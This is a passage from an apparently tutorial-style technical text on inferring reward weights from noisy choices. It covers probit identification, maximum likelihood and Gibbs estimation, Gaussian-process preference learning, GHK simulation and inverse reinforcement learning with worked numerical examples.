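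Sørensen and Fosgerau added that the inversion is continuous, so the recovered utilities are close to the true ones when the probabilities are close enough to the truth. They also showed how to compute the utilities that match the probabilities p, by maximising p · u − W(u) over u with one utility fixed at zero.

Full support matters because without it, different utility gaps can produce the same choice shares. Suppose the error difference between two options is either +1 or −1, with equal probability. Any utility gap between −1 and 1 then gives each option a 50 per cent share, so the observer learns only that the gap is in that range. An option that the agent never picks is also a problem, because a share of zero fits no finite utility under Gaussian noise and an unlimited range of utilities under noise with bounded support.

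### When the covariance is unknown

The one-to-one result assumes that the observer knows how the errors vary together. Researchers often choose the multinomial probit, the probit model for three or more options, because they want to estimate those correlations. Bunch (1991), in *Estimability in the Multinomial Probit Model*, worked out how much of the errors' covariance matrix they can estimate.

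For J options, the error covariance matrix has J(J + 1)/2 distinct entries. Choices depend only on the J − 1 differences between the errors, which have J(J − 1)/2 variances and covariances. Fixing the arbitrary scale removes one more, which leaves J(J − 1)/2 − 1. An observer can learn two of the six entries for three options, five of the ten for four options, and none for a pair. With a pair, both variances and the correlation affect only the standard deviation of a single difference, which serves as the unit of measurement. Bunch found that a published study of travel choices had missed this and assumed a free covariance parameter for two options.

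A model with the permitted number of parameters may still not be identified. Suppose a commuter chooses between two buses and a car. The two bus errors each have variance 1 and their covariance is r, while the car's error is independent with variance v. This model has two unknowns, which is the permitted number. Subtracting the car's error from each bus error gives two differences, each with variance 1 + v, and the covariance between them is r + v. Since the scale is arbitrary, the observer learns only their correlation:

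(r + v)/(1 + v)

The correlation between the two differences in utility, each bus minus the car, is 0.75 both when r = 0.5 and v = 1 and when r = 0 and v = 3. If the mean utilities are also √2 times as large in the second case, the two models predict the same choice probabilities. An observer therefore cannot tell whether the buses' utilities are correlated (r > 0) or the car's utility varies more than theirs (v > 1). Bunch reports that this specification appeared in a 1979 textbook and then in a simulation study, before Dansie pointed out the problem in 1985.

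Researchers can remove the surplus parameters by making an assumption, but the assumption may conflict with the data. In one of Bunch's examples, the error differences have variances of 1.5 and 1.2 and a covariance of −0.4. A model with independent errors could reproduce these numbers only if the third option's error had a variance of −0.4, and a variance cannot be negative. Bunch therefore recommends estimating the covariance of the differences first and interpreting it afterwards.

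Changing the features can reveal more about the noise than repeating the same menu. Suppose the agent picks A over B 69.1 per cent of the time, and 73.6 per cent of the time after both options double in size. Write g for the original utility gap and V for the variance that weight noise adds to it. Doubling the features doubles the gap and quadruples V but leaves the option noise alone, so the two shares give

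(2σ² + V)/g² = 4

(2σ² + 4V)/(4g²) = 2.5

The solution is σ = g and V = 2g². The agent has both kinds of noise, and the observer can measure the amount of each relative to the gap.

Even when the parameters are formally identified, different values may predict such similar choices that no realistic sample could distinguish them. Keane (1992), in *A Note on Identification in the Multinomial Probit Model*, showed that identification is "extremely tenuous" without exclusion restrictions, meaning features that affect the utility of one option and not the others. For example, when a bus fare rises, the observer can see whether passengers switch to the train or to the car, which is evidence about which errors are correlated. A commuter's income may affect the utility of every option. If the model gives income a separate coefficient for each option, changes in those coefficients can largely compensate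 for a wrong covariance matrix.

Keane warned that researchers who overlook the problem may report unreliable results. *Multinomial Probit and Multinomial Logit*, which compares the two models for voting research, similarly warns that weak identification is common in applications and hard to diagnose, and that the estimates can look plausible and still be arbitrary. It often favors the simpler logit for elections with several parties.

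In the linear reward model, each option's features enter only its own utility, and the same weights apply to all the options. This gives the model exclusion restrictions that many voting models lack. The restrictions help only if the features vary separately across options. If all fares rise and fall together, the observer never sees where passengers go when one fare changes alone.

### Uncertainty about the facts

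Laidlaw and Russell (2021) found in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that an observer can identify preferences more easily from uncertain decisions than from clear ones. Noise in an agent's utilities has a similar benefit, but the agent in their setting has no such noise and is instead unsure of the facts.

Their main example is an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The test results imply a probability q that the patient is having one. Treating a patient who isn't having a heart attack incurs a loss of c, and failing to treat one who is incurs a loss of 1 − c. The expected loss is therefore c(1 − q) from treating and (1 − c)q from not treating, so the doctor treats when q is at least c. This is a linear reward model in which an option's features are the probabilities of the two mistakes, and c determines the ratio of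 their weights.

Each decision gives the observer an upper or lower bound on c. If the doctor treats a patient with q = 0.3 and not one with q = 0.2, c must be above 0.2 and no higher than 0.3. But if the tests always settle the diagnosis, q is either 0 or 1, and doctors with very different values of c make the same decisions. Laidlaw and Russell proved that no method can then estimate c reliably, however many decisions the observer sees.

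When the cases are uncertain, the observer can estimate c to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

ln(2/δ)/(pε)

decisions, where p is the density of patients whose q is close to c. If q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, p equals 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. If patients near the threshold are a tenth as common, the number rises to 738. No method can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor.

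This doctor makes the same decision every time the same test results appear, so repeating a case adds no information. The observer learns from different cases near the point of indifference, just as the noise-free menus narrowed w₁/w₂. The observer must also know q for every patient, and can recover only the ratio of the two costs.

Laidlaw and Russell extended the analysis to doctors who make systematic mistakes, such as ignoring some of the test results. They considered this more realistic than random error, since a doctor is unlikely to randomly leave obvious heart attacks untreated. If the observer knows which results the doctor ignores, the same formula applies, with q recalculated from the results the doctor uses and p measured on this new scale. If the observer doesn't know, c may still be identifiable under an extra technical condition, but the number of decisions needed for their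 guarantee grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

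## Estimating the weights from choices among a few options

Two exact choice probabilities were enough to recover the weights (2, 1). A real observer sees only a finite number of choices, so the observed shares differ from the true probabilities by chance, and usually no weight vector matches every share when there are more menus than features. The standard solution is maximum likelihood, which selects the weights that make the observed choices most probable.

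### Maximum likelihood for pairs

For choice i, let dᵢ be the features of the picked option minus those of the rejected one, and let sᵢ = w · dᵢ/(√2σ). The agent makes this choice with probability Φ(sᵢ). If the choices are independent, their probabilities multiply, so the log-likelihood is a sum:

ℓ(w) = Σ log Φ(sᵢ)

Its gradient is

∇ℓ(w) = Σ λ(sᵢ) dᵢ/(√2σ), where λ(s) = φ(s)/Φ(s)

Each choice pulls the estimated weights towards the features of the picked option with strength λ, which is larger for less probable choices. With the true weights, the agent picks (1, 1) over (0, 0) 98.3 per cent of the time, so one pick of (0, 0) pulls 58 times as hard as one pick of (1, 1). The pulls sum to zero at the maximum of the likelihood.

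The log-likelihood is concave, so a search cannot get stuck at a lesser peak. To see this, note that λ(s), the slope of log Φ(s), has derivative −λ(s)(s + λ(s)). Since −λ(s) is the average of standard normal draws below s, it is less than s, so s + λ(s) is positive and the derivative is negative. Each log Φ(sᵢ) is therefore concave in sᵢ. Because sᵢ is linear in w, each term is also concave in w, and so is their sum.

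Suppose the agent meets each of the two menus 100 times, picking A over B 76 times and (1, 1) over (0, 0) 98 times. With σ = 1, the search starts at w = (0, 0), where the two options on each menu are equally likely and λ = 0.798. On the first menu, the agent picked A 52 more times than B, which contributes 52 × 0.798/√2 = 29.3 times (1, −1) to the gradient. The second menu contributes 54.2 times (1, 1), so the gradient is (83.5, 24.8). Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature, which here is 63.7 for each weight, and moves to (1.31, 0.39). The second step reaches (1.75, 0.75) and the fourth reaches (1.95, 0.95), where the search converges. The estimate differs from the true weights (2, 1) mainly because the agent picked (1, 1) 98 times rather than the expected 98.3.

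### How precise the estimates are

With n choices from a menu, the observed share has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by the slope of the probit curve converts this into a standard error for the utility gap:

SE(gap) = √2σ √(p(1 − p)/n) / φ(Φ⁻¹(p))

With 100 choices per menu, the 76.0 per cent menu gives w₁ − w₂ = 1 with a standard error of 0.19, and the 98.3 per cent menu gives w₁ + w₂ = 3 with a standard error of 0.43. The second share varies less, but the probit curve is so flat there that a small change in the share implies a large change in the utility gap. Since w₁ is half the sum of the two gaps and w₂ is half their difference, each weight has a standard error of 0.24, and halving that error would take four times as many choices.

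The observer can estimate a utility gap most precisely when the options are nearly tied, with a standard error of 0.18 when the gap is 0 and 0.93 when it is 4. But the observer learns only the proportions of the weights from a tie, because an agent that is indifferent between two options splits its choices evenly however long its weight vector is. To learn the length, the observer needs menus with a moderate gap. Replacing (1, 1) with (0.5, 0.5) halves the gap and its standard error, but the observer must then double the estimate to get w₁ + w₂, which doubles the standard error again. The best size for this option is about (0.74, 0.74), which the agent picks 94 per cent of the time, but this only lowers the standard error of w₁ + w₂ from 0.43 to 0.38.

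For any set of menus, the covariance matrix of the estimated weights is approximately the inverse of

Σ [φ(sᵢ)² / (Φ(sᵢ)Φ(−sᵢ))] dᵢdᵢ′/(2σ²)

Each choice adds information about the weights only in the direction of its feature difference. If the differences have a fixed length and are spread evenly over k features, the standard error of each weight after n choices is proportional to √(k/n). Doubling the number of features therefore doubles the number of choices needed for the same precision.

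Wang, Pan and Yan (2025), in *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects*, proved a similar rate for Thurstone's model with m items. Their estimator chooses scale positions that make every item's expected number of wins equal its actual number. If the positions stay within a fixed range and a fixed fraction of the pairs are compared, the largest error shrinks at least as fast as √(log m/m). There are about m unknowns and on the order of m² comparisons, so √(k/n) is about 1/√m, and the logarithm appears because the bound covers the worst item. The bound weakens quickly when few pairs are compared, as in American college football, where a team plays at most 14 of the other 119.

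### Perfectly separated data

The agent in the example has an 18 per cent chance of picking (1, 1) all 100 times. If it does, the likelihood has no maximum, because raising w₁ + w₂ always brings the predicted share of (1, 1) choices closer to 100 per cent. With only 20 choices, the chance that the agent picks (1, 1) every time is 71 per cent.

If the feature differences dᵢ span the feature space, the estimate fails to exist exactly when some non-zero vector v satisfies v · dᵢ ≥ 0 for every choice i. The noise-free model uses the same inequalities, so the probit estimate does not exist for data that a noise-free model can fit. Wang and colleagues show that their estimator for Thurstone's model also fails to exist when one group of items wins every comparison with the rest.

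A Gaussian prior repairs the problem. If the observer believes beforehand that each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, the quantity to maximise becomes

ℓ(w) − (w₁² + … + wₖ²)/(2τ²)

The log-likelihood can never exceed zero and the penalty grows without limit as the weights grow, so the estimates are always finite. With 100 picks out of 100 on the second menu, the estimate of w₁ + w₂ is 3.4 for τ = 1, 4.0 for τ = 2 and 5.3 for τ = 10, while the estimate of w₁ − w₂ stays between 0.98 and 1.00. The choices show that the sum is large, but the prior determines how large the estimate is.

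*Convergence complexity analysis of Albert and Chib's algorithm for Bayesian probit regression* (2017) notes that Bayesian estimation with a Gaussian prior always gives a valid probability distribution over the weights, but a flat prior, which treats all weights as equally likely, does so only under conditions on the data that rule out separation.

### Drawing utilities and weights in turn

Maximum likelihood gives one weight vector and a standard error that is accurate only in large samples. A Bayesian observer wants the posterior distribution over all possible weight vectors given the choices. There is no convenient formula for averages over this distribution when there are many choices, but Albert and Chib found a simple way to sample from it in 1993.

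If the observer could see the noisy utilities, estimating the weights would be an ordinary linear regression. Albert and Chib therefore treated the utilities as additional unknowns. Let v = w/(√2σ), and let zᵢ be the noisy utility of the picked option minus that of the rejected one, in the same units. The algorithm, which *Mixing times of data-augmentation Gibbs samplers for high-dimensional probit regression* (2025) sets out for a Gaussian prior with mean m and covariance Q⁻¹, alternates between two draws:

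1. Given v, draw each zᵢ from a normal distribution with mean v · dᵢ and variance 1, restricted to positive values because the agent picked the option with the higher noisy utility.
2. Given all the zᵢ, draw v from a normal distribution with mean (D′D + Q)⁻¹(Qm + D′z) and covariance (D′D + Q)⁻¹, where the rows of D are the feature differences dᵢ.

In the example with 76 and 98 picks, the observer again starts from zero weights. The first draws of zᵢ average about 0.80, and with a flat prior the regression then gives weights centred on (0.83, 0.25). The observer draws new weights from this distribution, uses them to draw the next utilities, and repeats both steps. After an initial stretch, which the observer discards, the weight vectors are draws from the posterior. Each draw varies by only about 0.10 around its regression mean, less than half the posterior's width, so consecutive draws are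 similar and the observer needs many of them.

Albert and Chib used a flat prior, according to *Convergence properties of Gibbs samplers for Bayesian probit regression with proper priors* (2016), so an observer who follows them exactly must first check for separation. The method also works for longer menus. As *Bayesian conjugacy in probit, tobit, multinomial probit and extensions* (2022) explains, combining a Gaussian prior on the weights with Gaussian utilities gives a Gaussian update, whatever rule turns the utilities into choices.

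### Rewards that are not linear

If the observer doesn't know which features would make the reward linear, they can replace w · x with an unknown function f(x) and use a Gaussian process as the prior over f. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of options are jointly Gaussian. The observer specifies how strongly the values at two options x and x′ are correlated, for example with exp(−θ‖x − x′‖²), so that similar options probably have similar rewards. The linear model with independent Gaussian priors of variance τ² on the weights is a special case, in which the rewards of x and x′ have covariance τ² x · x′.

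Chu and Ghahramani proposed this approach to preference learning in 2005. They kept the probit formula for the choices but replaced the linear utility gap with f(x_A) − f(x_B). The posterior is not Gaussian, so they used Laplace's approximation, which finds the most probable function values and fits a Gaussian with the same curvature at that point. Benavoli and Azzimonti recount that work in 2021 identified the exact posterior as a skewed version of the Gaussian process and showed how to sample from it efficiently.

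The drawback of this flexibility is that the observer learns rewards for options and their neighbours but no weights. Where the data are sparse, the estimate stays close to the prior, whereas a linear model extrapolates.

### Choosing the questions

An observer who can decide what to ask needs fewer answers. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, combined the Gaussian process and the probit formula with a rule for choosing each question. A robot shows a person two trajectories, meaning two complete movements, and asks which is better. It selects the pair with the highest expected information gain:

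H(answer) − average over f of H(answer given f)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is large when the observer cannot predict the answer. The second is small when the person would answer reliably if f were known. If the observer thinks a utility gap is equally likely to be +3 or −3, with σ = 1, the observer cannot predict the answer but the person can choose easily, so the question provides 0.88 bits of information. If the observer knows that the gap is zero, the answer is just as unpredictable but provides no information. The rule therefore never favours showing the same trajectory twice, a mistake that an earlier selection method could make.

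Bıyık and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks. In one, a car reacts to another car cutting in front, and the reward depends on distance, speed, heading and lane position. In the other, a robot hits a falling capsule into a basket, and the reward depends on the capsule's horizontal range and number of flips. Simulated people answered up to 200 questions with Gaussian noise, and the researchers compared the learned rewards' predictions with noiseless answers to new questions. They ran each test with five random reward functions. When the true reward was quadratic, the Gaussian process predicted answers better than a linear model, whose accuracy varied widely. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process caught up. Learning was also faster with chosen questions than with random ones, although Bıyık and colleagues note that the size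 of this advantage depends on how they sampled the test trajectories.

They then asked ten people to teach a real robot a form of mini-golf. Each person privately assigned scores to eight targets, and the robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. Each method learned from 15 comparisons per person.

| Method | Correct predictions | Rating of final shot (1–9) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
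| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear reward, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |

The comparison with the linear model is somewhat one-sided, because a reward that is linear in speed and angle is always highest at an extreme shot and so cannot represent a preference for a target in the middle. The test was also small, with five questions per person, so 74 per cent means 37 correct predictions out of 50. The comparison between chosen and random questions is fairer, since both used the same model, and the ratings support its result.

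Since then, researchers have used Gaussian-process preference models to search for a person's favourite option through comparisons, and others have asked language models adaptively chosen questions. In 2024, Benavoli and Azzimonti published software that fits several such models, including versions for people who cannot tell similar options apart or who have several conflicting utilities.

### Simulating probabilities for three or more options

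With three or more options and correlated errors, the observer has to approximate the choice probabilities numerically. The simplest way is to draw many sets of errors and count how often the chosen option has the highest utility. But this count changes in jumps as the weights vary, so gradient-based searches don't work, and it can be zero, which leaves the log-likelihood undefined.

The GHK simulator, named after Geweke, Hajivassiliou and Keane, avoids both problems by handling one rejected option at a time. R-universe's *6. Multinomial probit*, a guide to software for choice models, gives the general steps. In the earlier menu where A, B and C have utilities 2, 1 and 3 and σ = 1, the agent picks A if ε_B − ε_A is below 1 and ε_C − ε_A is below −1. The simulator estimates the probability of this as follows:

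1. Compute the probability that A beats B, which is Φ(1/√2) = 0.760.
2. Draw a value of ε_B − ε_A that satisfies the first condition. To do this, draw a number r evenly between 0 and 1 and set η = Φ⁻¹(0.760r), so that ε_B − ε_A = √2η. If r = 0.5, then η = −0.305.
3. Compute the probability that A also beats C, given this draw. The two differences share ε_A, so ε_C − ε_A now has mean 0.707η = −0.216 and standard deviation 1.225. The probability that it is below −1 is Φ(−0.640) = 0.261.
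4. Multiply the two probabilities, which gives 0.198.
5. Repeat with new values of r and average the products.

With r = 0.1 and r = 0.9, the products are 0.383 and 0.104. The average of the three is 0.229, already close to the true probability of 0.224. Each additional option adds one draw and one factor. The estimate changes smoothly with the weights, is never zero, and is correct on average for any number of draws.

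Simulated maximum likelihood puts these estimates into the log-likelihood. This introduces a bias, because the logarithm of a noisy estimate is too low on average. The three products above have an average logarithm of −1.61, while the logarithm of their average is −1.48. The bias disappears in large samples only if the number of draws per choice grows faster than the square root of the number of choices.

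McFadden's method of simulated moments (1989) avoids the logarithm. It looks for weights at which the prediction errors cancel:

Σᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ (yᵢⱼ − P̂ᵢⱼ) = 0

Here yᵢⱼ is 1 if the agent picked option j on occasion i and 0 otherwise, P̂ᵢⱼ is the simulated probability of that pick, and the multipliers Wᵢⱼ determine how much each difference between yᵢⱼ and P̂ᵢⱼ counts. The simulation errors enter the sum directly, so they average out over many choices even if the observer uses only a few draws for each. The best multipliers are the slopes of log Pᵢⱼ with respect to the parameters. With exact probabilities, they would give the maximum likelihood estimate. The observer must simulate these slopes with separate draws so that their errors aren't correlated with those in P̂ᵢⱼ.

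### How well the multinomial probit recovers weights

Geweke, Keane and Runkle (1994), in *Alternative Computational Approaches to Inference in the Multinomial Probit Model*, compared these methods on artificial choices among seven options. Their first experiment used ten data sets of 5,000 choices each, with independent features and independent noise of equal variance across options. The second used 50 data sets of 5,000 choices each, generated with features and parameters taken from real ketchup purchases. Prices in these data move together, and the error variances differ widely between products. The table gives the typical (root mean square) error in the weight of the product attribute when all products share one weight and the observer must also estimate the full error covariance.

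| Method | Independent features (true weight 0.707) | Ketchup data (true weight −1.981) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bayesian data augmentation | 0.043 | 0.121 |
| Simulated maximum likelihood, GHK | 0.057 | 0.122 |
| Simulated moments, GHK | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| Simulated moments, smoothed counts | 0.075–0.091 | not tested |

The smoothed counts, which replace the agent's choice of the best option in each draw with a softmax, did worst throughout. Of the other three methods, Geweke and colleagues judged the Bayesian one slightly better overall. On the ketchup data, simulated moments gave reasonable results only when the search started from the simulated maximum likelihood estimates.

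In the ketchup experiment, the estimates of the shared weight were within about 6 per cent of the true value, but those of other parameters were much less accurate. One product's baseline utility was −0.95, and the average estimates were −1.04 for the Bayesian method and −1.59 for the other two. For a covariance parameter with a true value of 1.48, the average estimates were 1.28, 0.91 and 0.85. When one method erred substantially, the others usually erred in the same direction, so the main problem was probably that 5,000 choices contained too little information. With 1,000 choices in the first experiment, all the methods failed to produce estimates for some of the models.

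Estimating the covariance also made the weights less precise. In the first experiment, the option errors were independent and had equal variances. The error of simulated moments with GHK fell from 0.064 to 0.020 when Geweke and colleagues constrained the option errors to be independent, and to 0.011 when they also constrained the variances to be equal.

### Larger data sets

In *Scalable likelihood-based inference for limited dependent variable models*, Frazier, Loaiza-Maya and Nibbering (2026) made the probit practical for much larger samples. Their method begins like Albert and Chib's, by drawing the unseen utilities given the current weights and the observed choices. It then computes the gradient as if these utilities were real data, moves the parameters a small step along it, and repeats. The gradient from a single draw is noisy but correct on average, so the noise cancels over many steps.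 The final estimate is the average of the parameter values from the later steps. Frazier and colleagues proved that this estimate has the same large-sample accuracy as exact maximum likelihood if the number of steps grows faster than the square root of the number of choices.

They tested the method on 1,000 artificial data sets for each design. With seven options and 20,000 choices, its typical error across all parameters was 0.097, compared with 0.088 for simulated maximum likelihood, but it took 3 minutes instead of 23. With three options, the two methods and exact maximum likelihood were almost equally accurate, and simulated maximum likelihood was the fastest.

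Frazier and colleagues then fitted a ten-brand model to 1,070,436 pasta purchases from an American grocer. They tested the assumption that every brand has independent noise of equal size and rejected it, with a test statistic of 9,452 against a threshold of 69. The result shows that shoppers' unexplained tastes for different brands are correlated, unequal in size, or both. The statistic doesn't measure how much the assumption would distort the estimated price weight, because a sample this large would reveal even a small departure.

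*Scalable Variational Inference for Multinomial Probit Models under Large Choice Sets* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster method that approximates the unseen utilities. A neural network predicts their distribution from the features and the choice, and a smooth function replaces the step of picking the highest utility. The method fitted a model with 20 options and a million choices in about 28 minutes, roughly 36 times faster than an earlier approximation, and estimated the parameters more accurately. It produces only a point estimate, so the observer must refit the model to resampled data to get standard errors.

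## Agents that plan ahead

The estimators described so far ignore what each choice leads to. For example, a driver may take a slow road to reach a fast one, and an observer who looked only at the slow road would wrongly conclude that the driver prefers slow roads.

### Rewards, action values and feature expectations

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a sequence of decisions. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor β between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t periods from now counts βᵗ times as much as the same reward today. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected discounted total from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Without noise, it satisfies the Bellman equation:

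Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′)

The sum is over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there.

If each reward is a weighted sum of features, the discounted total of the rewards is the same weighted sum of the features' discounted totals. The feature expectation μ(s,a) is the expected value of those totals, so Q(s,a) = w · μ(s,a).

Suppose picking A = (1, 0) ends the problem, while picking B = (0, 1) brings the agent a further (0, 2) in the next period. With β = 0.9, the feature expectations are (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) + 0.9 × (0, 2) = (0, 2.8) for B. An agent with weights (2, 1) values them at 2 and 2.8. With option noise of σ = 1, the agent picks B with probability Φ(0.8/√2), or 71 per cent. An observer who ignored the second period would conclude that w₂ exceeds w₁ by 0.8, when w₂ is actually 1 less than w₁.

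The probit formula therefore still works if feature expectations replace features. But feature expectations depend on the agent's later choices, which depend on the weights the observer is trying to find. The later choices are noisy too, so the observer must also decide whether the agent takes its own future noise into account.

### Noise that the agent does not plan for

In the simpler model, the agent calculates Q as if it will always pick the best action, and noise affects only its current comparison of actions. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007, uses this model with softmax choices. Rawat and Rust point out that it treats random choice as a failure to optimise.

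Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, built a version with Gaussian noise. They gave the rewards of each action a Gaussian-process prior, so that an action probably has similar rewards in similar states. They then summarised the agent's behaviour in each observed state as a preference graph with two layers. The actions that the agent took are in the top layer and the others are in the bottom layer. An arrow from a top action a to a bottom action b means that the agent prefers a, which has probability

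Φ( (Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)) / (√2 σ) )

If the agent took several actions in the same state, the graph links them as equally good. The likelihood of such a link is proportional to exp(−½(Q(s,a) − Q(s,b))²), which is highest when the two Q-values are equal.

Qiao and Beling calculate Q by assuming that the agent will follow the observed actions from then on. This makes every Q a linear function of the unknown rewards, so the log posterior is concave, like the log-likelihood for pairs. Newton's method finds its maximum, and the Gaussian process then predicts rewards for states the observer never saw.

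The likelihood is approximate when there are more than two actions. If the agent picks one action out of five, the formula multiplies four pairwise probabilities as if the agent had drawn new noise for each comparison. The same shortcut gave 0.182 instead of 0.224 for the menu of A, B and C.

Qiao and Beling tested the method on two simulated problems. In the first, an agent crosses a grid with obstacles to reach a goal. It can stay still or try to move in one of four directions. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.65, goes another way with probability 0.2, and leaves the agent in place with probability 0.15. They compared the Gaussian process with Ng and Russell's linear method and with a Gaussian prior that allowed no noise in the choices. Given the agent's complete policy, all three methods found rewards that made that policy optimal.

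A reinforcement learning program worked out that policy fastest from the Gaussian-process rewards. On a 10 × 10 grid, it took 1.2 seconds with those rewards, 2.1 with the ones from the noise-free prior and 2.6 with the linear ones. On a 30 × 30 grid, the times were 35, 64 and 75 seconds. Qiao and Beling also used 1,000 new grid problems to test rewards learned from only some of the agent's decisions. Programs trained on the Gaussian-process rewards reached the teacher's goal more often than those trained on the linear ones, especially when there were few observations.

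In the second problem, a car too weak to drive straight out of a valley must first reverse up one slope to gather speed for the other. Qiao and Beling divided the car's positions and velocities into 120 states and used observations from 60 of them. A driver trained on the recovered reward needed about as many steps to escape as one trained on the true reward.

Neither experiment compares the recovered rewards with the true ones, so both measure only imitation. The faster training may even come from differences between the recovered and true rewards. Qiao and Beling suspect that their method changes the reward in a way that gives the learner more frequent feedback.

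Recovered rewards can still carry information that is hard to see in behaviour. In a later experiment, Qiao and Beling (2013, *Behavior Pattern Recognition using A New Representation Model*) simulated 400 agents whose rewards were noisy copies of one of two reward functions, and tried to sort them into the two groups using six-step trajectories. They scored the sorting from 0 (unrelated to the true groups) to 1 (perfect). With 16 trajectories per agent, sorting by Gaussian-process rewards scored 0.78 and sorting by feature expectations scored 0.02. With only four trajectories, both scored below 0.01.

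### Shocks that the agent expects

Economists usually assume that the agent plans for the noise. Before each decision, the agent sees a new shock ε(a) to the reward of each action. It doesn't know its future shocks, but it knows their distribution and knows it will be able to respond to them. For example, a commuter can't predict next month's weather but can expect to drive on wet days and cycle on dry ones.

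In state s, the agent picks the action with the highest Q(s,a) + ε(a). When it reaches the next state, it will see new shocks and again pick the best action. The average value of doing so is the expected maximum W, the function whose slopes are the choice probabilities. W therefore replaces the ordinary maximum in the Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) W(Q(s′,·))

This equation requires that the shocks are added to the reward and are independent across periods, given the state. If today's shock helped predict tomorrow's, the agent would have to treat it as part of the state.

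The equation has exactly one solution for any noise distribution with a finite mean, including the Gaussian. An observer can find it by starting from any guess at Q and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Because the slopes of W are probabilities that sum to 1, an error of at most δ in the values of Q causes an error of at most δ in W. The error in the next version of Q is then at most βδ, so the error shrinks to at most β times its previous size in each round.

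For two actions with independent Gaussian shocks, W has a simple formula. The better of two noisy values equals the second value plus the amount, if any, by which the first exceeds it. Write Δ for Q_A − Q_B and θ for √2σ, the standard deviation of the difference between the shocks. Averaging over the shocks gives

W = Q_B + Δ Φ(Δ/θ) + θ φ(Δ/θ)

With Q = (2, 1) and σ = 1, this is 1 + 0.760 + 0.439 = 2.20. An agent that ignored its future shocks would value the same state at 2.

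The extra 0.20 changes behaviour. Suppose the agent must choose today between a place that will offer both A and B tomorrow and a place that will offer only A, and neither move itself gives any reward. An agent that ignores its future shocks is indifferent, but one that expects them values the first place at 0.9 × 2.20 = 1.98 and the second at 0.9 × 2 = 1.80, so it picks the first 55 per cent of the time. It would give up some reward for a wider choice, even though the additional option is worse on average.

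Independent shocks can exaggerate this preference. If only D = (0.99, 0.02), the second bus on almost the same route, is added to A, option noise with σ = 1 raises the value of the state from 2 to 2.56. Weight noise with unit variances raises it only to 2.01, because the errors in the two buses' utilities are almost identical. An observer who wrongly assumes independent shocks will therefore expect the agent to give up utility for a choice between options that hardly differ.

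### Gumbel shocks and maximum entropy

The equation is much easier to solve with Gumbel shocks. Write κ for the Gumbel scale, since s now denotes a state. The best of several noisy values is below v only if all of them are, so its distribution function is a product:

∏ exp(−exp(−(v − Q(s,a))/κ)) = exp(−exp(−v/κ) Σ exp(Q(s,a)/κ))

If the shocks are independent Gumbel draws with scale κ, the maximum of Q(s,a) plus its shock over the actions also has a Gumbel distribution with scale κ, shifted by κ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/κ). If each shock has mean zero, that shift is the expected maximum. Substituting it for W gives the soft Bellman equation, and the agent's choices follow the softmax formula with Q in place of the utilities. For Q = (2, 1), with κ set so that the agent picks A 76.0 per cent of the time, the expected maximum is 2.24, close to the value of 2.20 under Gaussian noise.

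The maximum of several Gaussian variables isn't Gaussian, so this shortcut fails for Gaussian noise. With more than two actions, the observer generally has to approximate both the expected maximum and the choice probabilities numerically in every state.

Rust introduced the Gumbel version in 1987 to study when a bus company replaced its engines. O'Briant (2024) explains in *The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that engine prices had varied too little for an ordinary regression to show how demand responds to price. Rust instead inferred the costs from the timing of the replacements. Economists call this kind of model dynamic discrete choice.

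Computer scientists derived the same equations differently. In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, the observer looks for the most random behaviour whose feature expectations match the agent's. The solution is a softmax policy, and the reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers on the matching constraints. The algorithm solves the soft Bellman equation for the current weights, computes the resulting feature expectations, and adjusts each weight in proportion to the remaining mismatch. Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the routes in held-out data.

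Rawat and Rust show that the Gumbel-shock and maximum-entropy models are equivalent because the average Gumbel shock of the chosen action equals κ times the entropy of the choice. Economists count this amount as part of the agent's reward, while in the maximum-entropy model it represents a preference for acting randomly. With Gaussian shocks and two actions, the corresponding amount is θφ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where p is the probability of picking A. This amount isn't proportional to the entropy, so a maximum-entropy algorithm only approximates an agent with Gaussian noise.

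### Two ways to estimate the weights

Rust's nested fixed-point algorithm computes maximum likelihood estimates of the weights, the values that make the observed actions most probable. An outer loop searches over sets of weights. For each set, an inner loop solves the Bellman equation and computes the choice probabilities. The usual method for solving the equation takes a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of states, and the algorithm must repeat it for every set of weights it tries.

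Normal shocks leave the outer loop unchanged but slow the inner loop. O'Briant computes each choice probability as a multivariate normal integral, as for a single menu, but the inner loop requires these integrals for every state.

Hotz and Miller's two-step method avoids the inner loop. The first step uses the observed choice frequencies and moves between states to compute the feature expectations and the average shocks of the chosen actions, which does not require knowing the weights. The second step fits an ordinary choice model with feature expectations in place of features.

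The choice between the two places shows how this works under normal shocks. At the place that offers both options, the observer sees the agent pick A 76.0 per cent of the time. The average features there are (0.760, 0.240), and the average shock of the chosen option is √2 φ(Φ⁻¹(0.760)) = 0.44. The place is therefore worth 0.760w₁ + 0.240w₂ + 0.44, compared with w₁ for the place that offers only A. After discounting, the difference is

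0.395 − 0.216(w₁ − w₂)

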